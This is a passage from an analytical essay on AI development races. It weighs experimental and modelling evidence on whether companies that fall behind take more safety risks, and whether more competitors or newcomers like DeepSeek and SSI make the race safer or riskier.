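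The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe option 50% of the time would choose it 57% of the time when one step behind. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices.

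The effect also reverses after a player makes an unsafe choice. When the coefficients are added up for a player who has just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, being one step behind lowers a 50% chance of choosing it again to about 46%. In a simpler regression that gives race position a single effect, players who were behind chose the unsafe option slightly less often, though chance could explain the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that companies that fall behind will generally become less careful.

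It provides better evidence that people copy their opponents. When a player had just chosen the safe option and the opponent the unsafe one, the player's odds of switching to the unsafe option were about 83% higher than when both had chosen the safe one, an increase from 50% to about 65%. This is still only an association, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the race.

The players are a limited guide to how companies behave. They risked small sums over a few rounds and had no regulators, staff or reputation to worry about, all of which might make a company more careful. But a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies would bear a smaller share of the damage, so they might take more risk than the players did. Players also saw every choice their opponent had made, while companies rarely have such a full view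 of their rivals. Every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding a third would make the race less safe.

### The case for more competitors

With fewer competitors, each would have more power. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan include no harm from concentrated power in itself, so they can't be used to compare that danger with the danger of racing.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts placed competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. Even with practical safeguards in place, they saw a more than 10% chance that centralisation would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance for competitive dynamics below 10%. The experts therefore seem to consider racing easier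 to fix than concentrated power, which is an argument against reducing racing by protecting a few incumbents. However, these are opinions about events with no track record, so small differences between them mean little.

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government efforts to slow development could mainly protect incumbents' profits. A costly licence might keep out careless new companies, but it would also keep out those founded to focus on safety, as Anthropic was.

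Competition can also improve safety if customers want safer products. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to prefer one that attackers can't easily hijack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, although the race for market dominance limits how much they can spend.

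This argument works best for accidents that hurt the customer who chose the product. A catastrophe would also hurt people who had paid extra for a safer competitor's product, so paying extra gives them little protection. Customers also can't check most of a developer's safety work, especially the tests it runs before release.

Many newcomers may be too far behind to affect the leaders. A RAND report on AGI describes two views of how long a lead can last. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, and only the timing is uncertain. In the other, AGI lets the leader stay ahead permanently. If the first view is right, a newcomer that is harmless today may join the race later. If the second is right, newcomers matter less for safety but also do less to prevent one company from dominating.

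### Which newcomers change the race

The effect of a new company depends on whether it reaches the frontier and whether its resources are new or would otherwise have gone to existing developers. Combining the models gives roughly these predictions.

| | New resources | Resources taken from other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the frontier | Developers usually race harder, and total risk rises (Gan) | A larger share of the pool goes to speed, and risk rises (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
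| Stays far behind | Little effect on the leaders, though its own products can do harm | Leaders have less money and move more slowly, but may also spend less on safety |

Application companies belong in neither row, but as customers they can still affect the race if their spending increases the prize for leading it. In Gan's model, reducing the prize's share of what is at stake from 50% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A launch could therefore speed up the race by creating thousands of paying customers, even if no new model developer appeared.

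DeepSeek has come closest among the model developers to showing that a newcomer can reach the frontier, since R1 roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models. But a single match doesn't show that a company will influence the leaders for long. It would be more useful to track how many months each newcomer trails the best model on the same tests, and whether the leaders shorten their safety testing when that gap narrows. Companies such as SSI, which has no public model, can't yet be placed in either row, though rivals may still respond to SSI if they believe it is close to the frontier.

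It is also hard to tell whether a newcomer's resources are new to the industry. Little of the growth in American AI funding in early 2026 seems to have come at the expense of other startups, but some of the money that went to neolabs might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic. Even money that is new to the industry may not add much computing power at first. If chipmakers are already selling all they can produce, a newcomer with $5 billion takes chips that another developer would have bought. In that case, the fixed pool reasonably describes the first year or two, and Gan's assumption fits better after chipmakers have had time to expand production.
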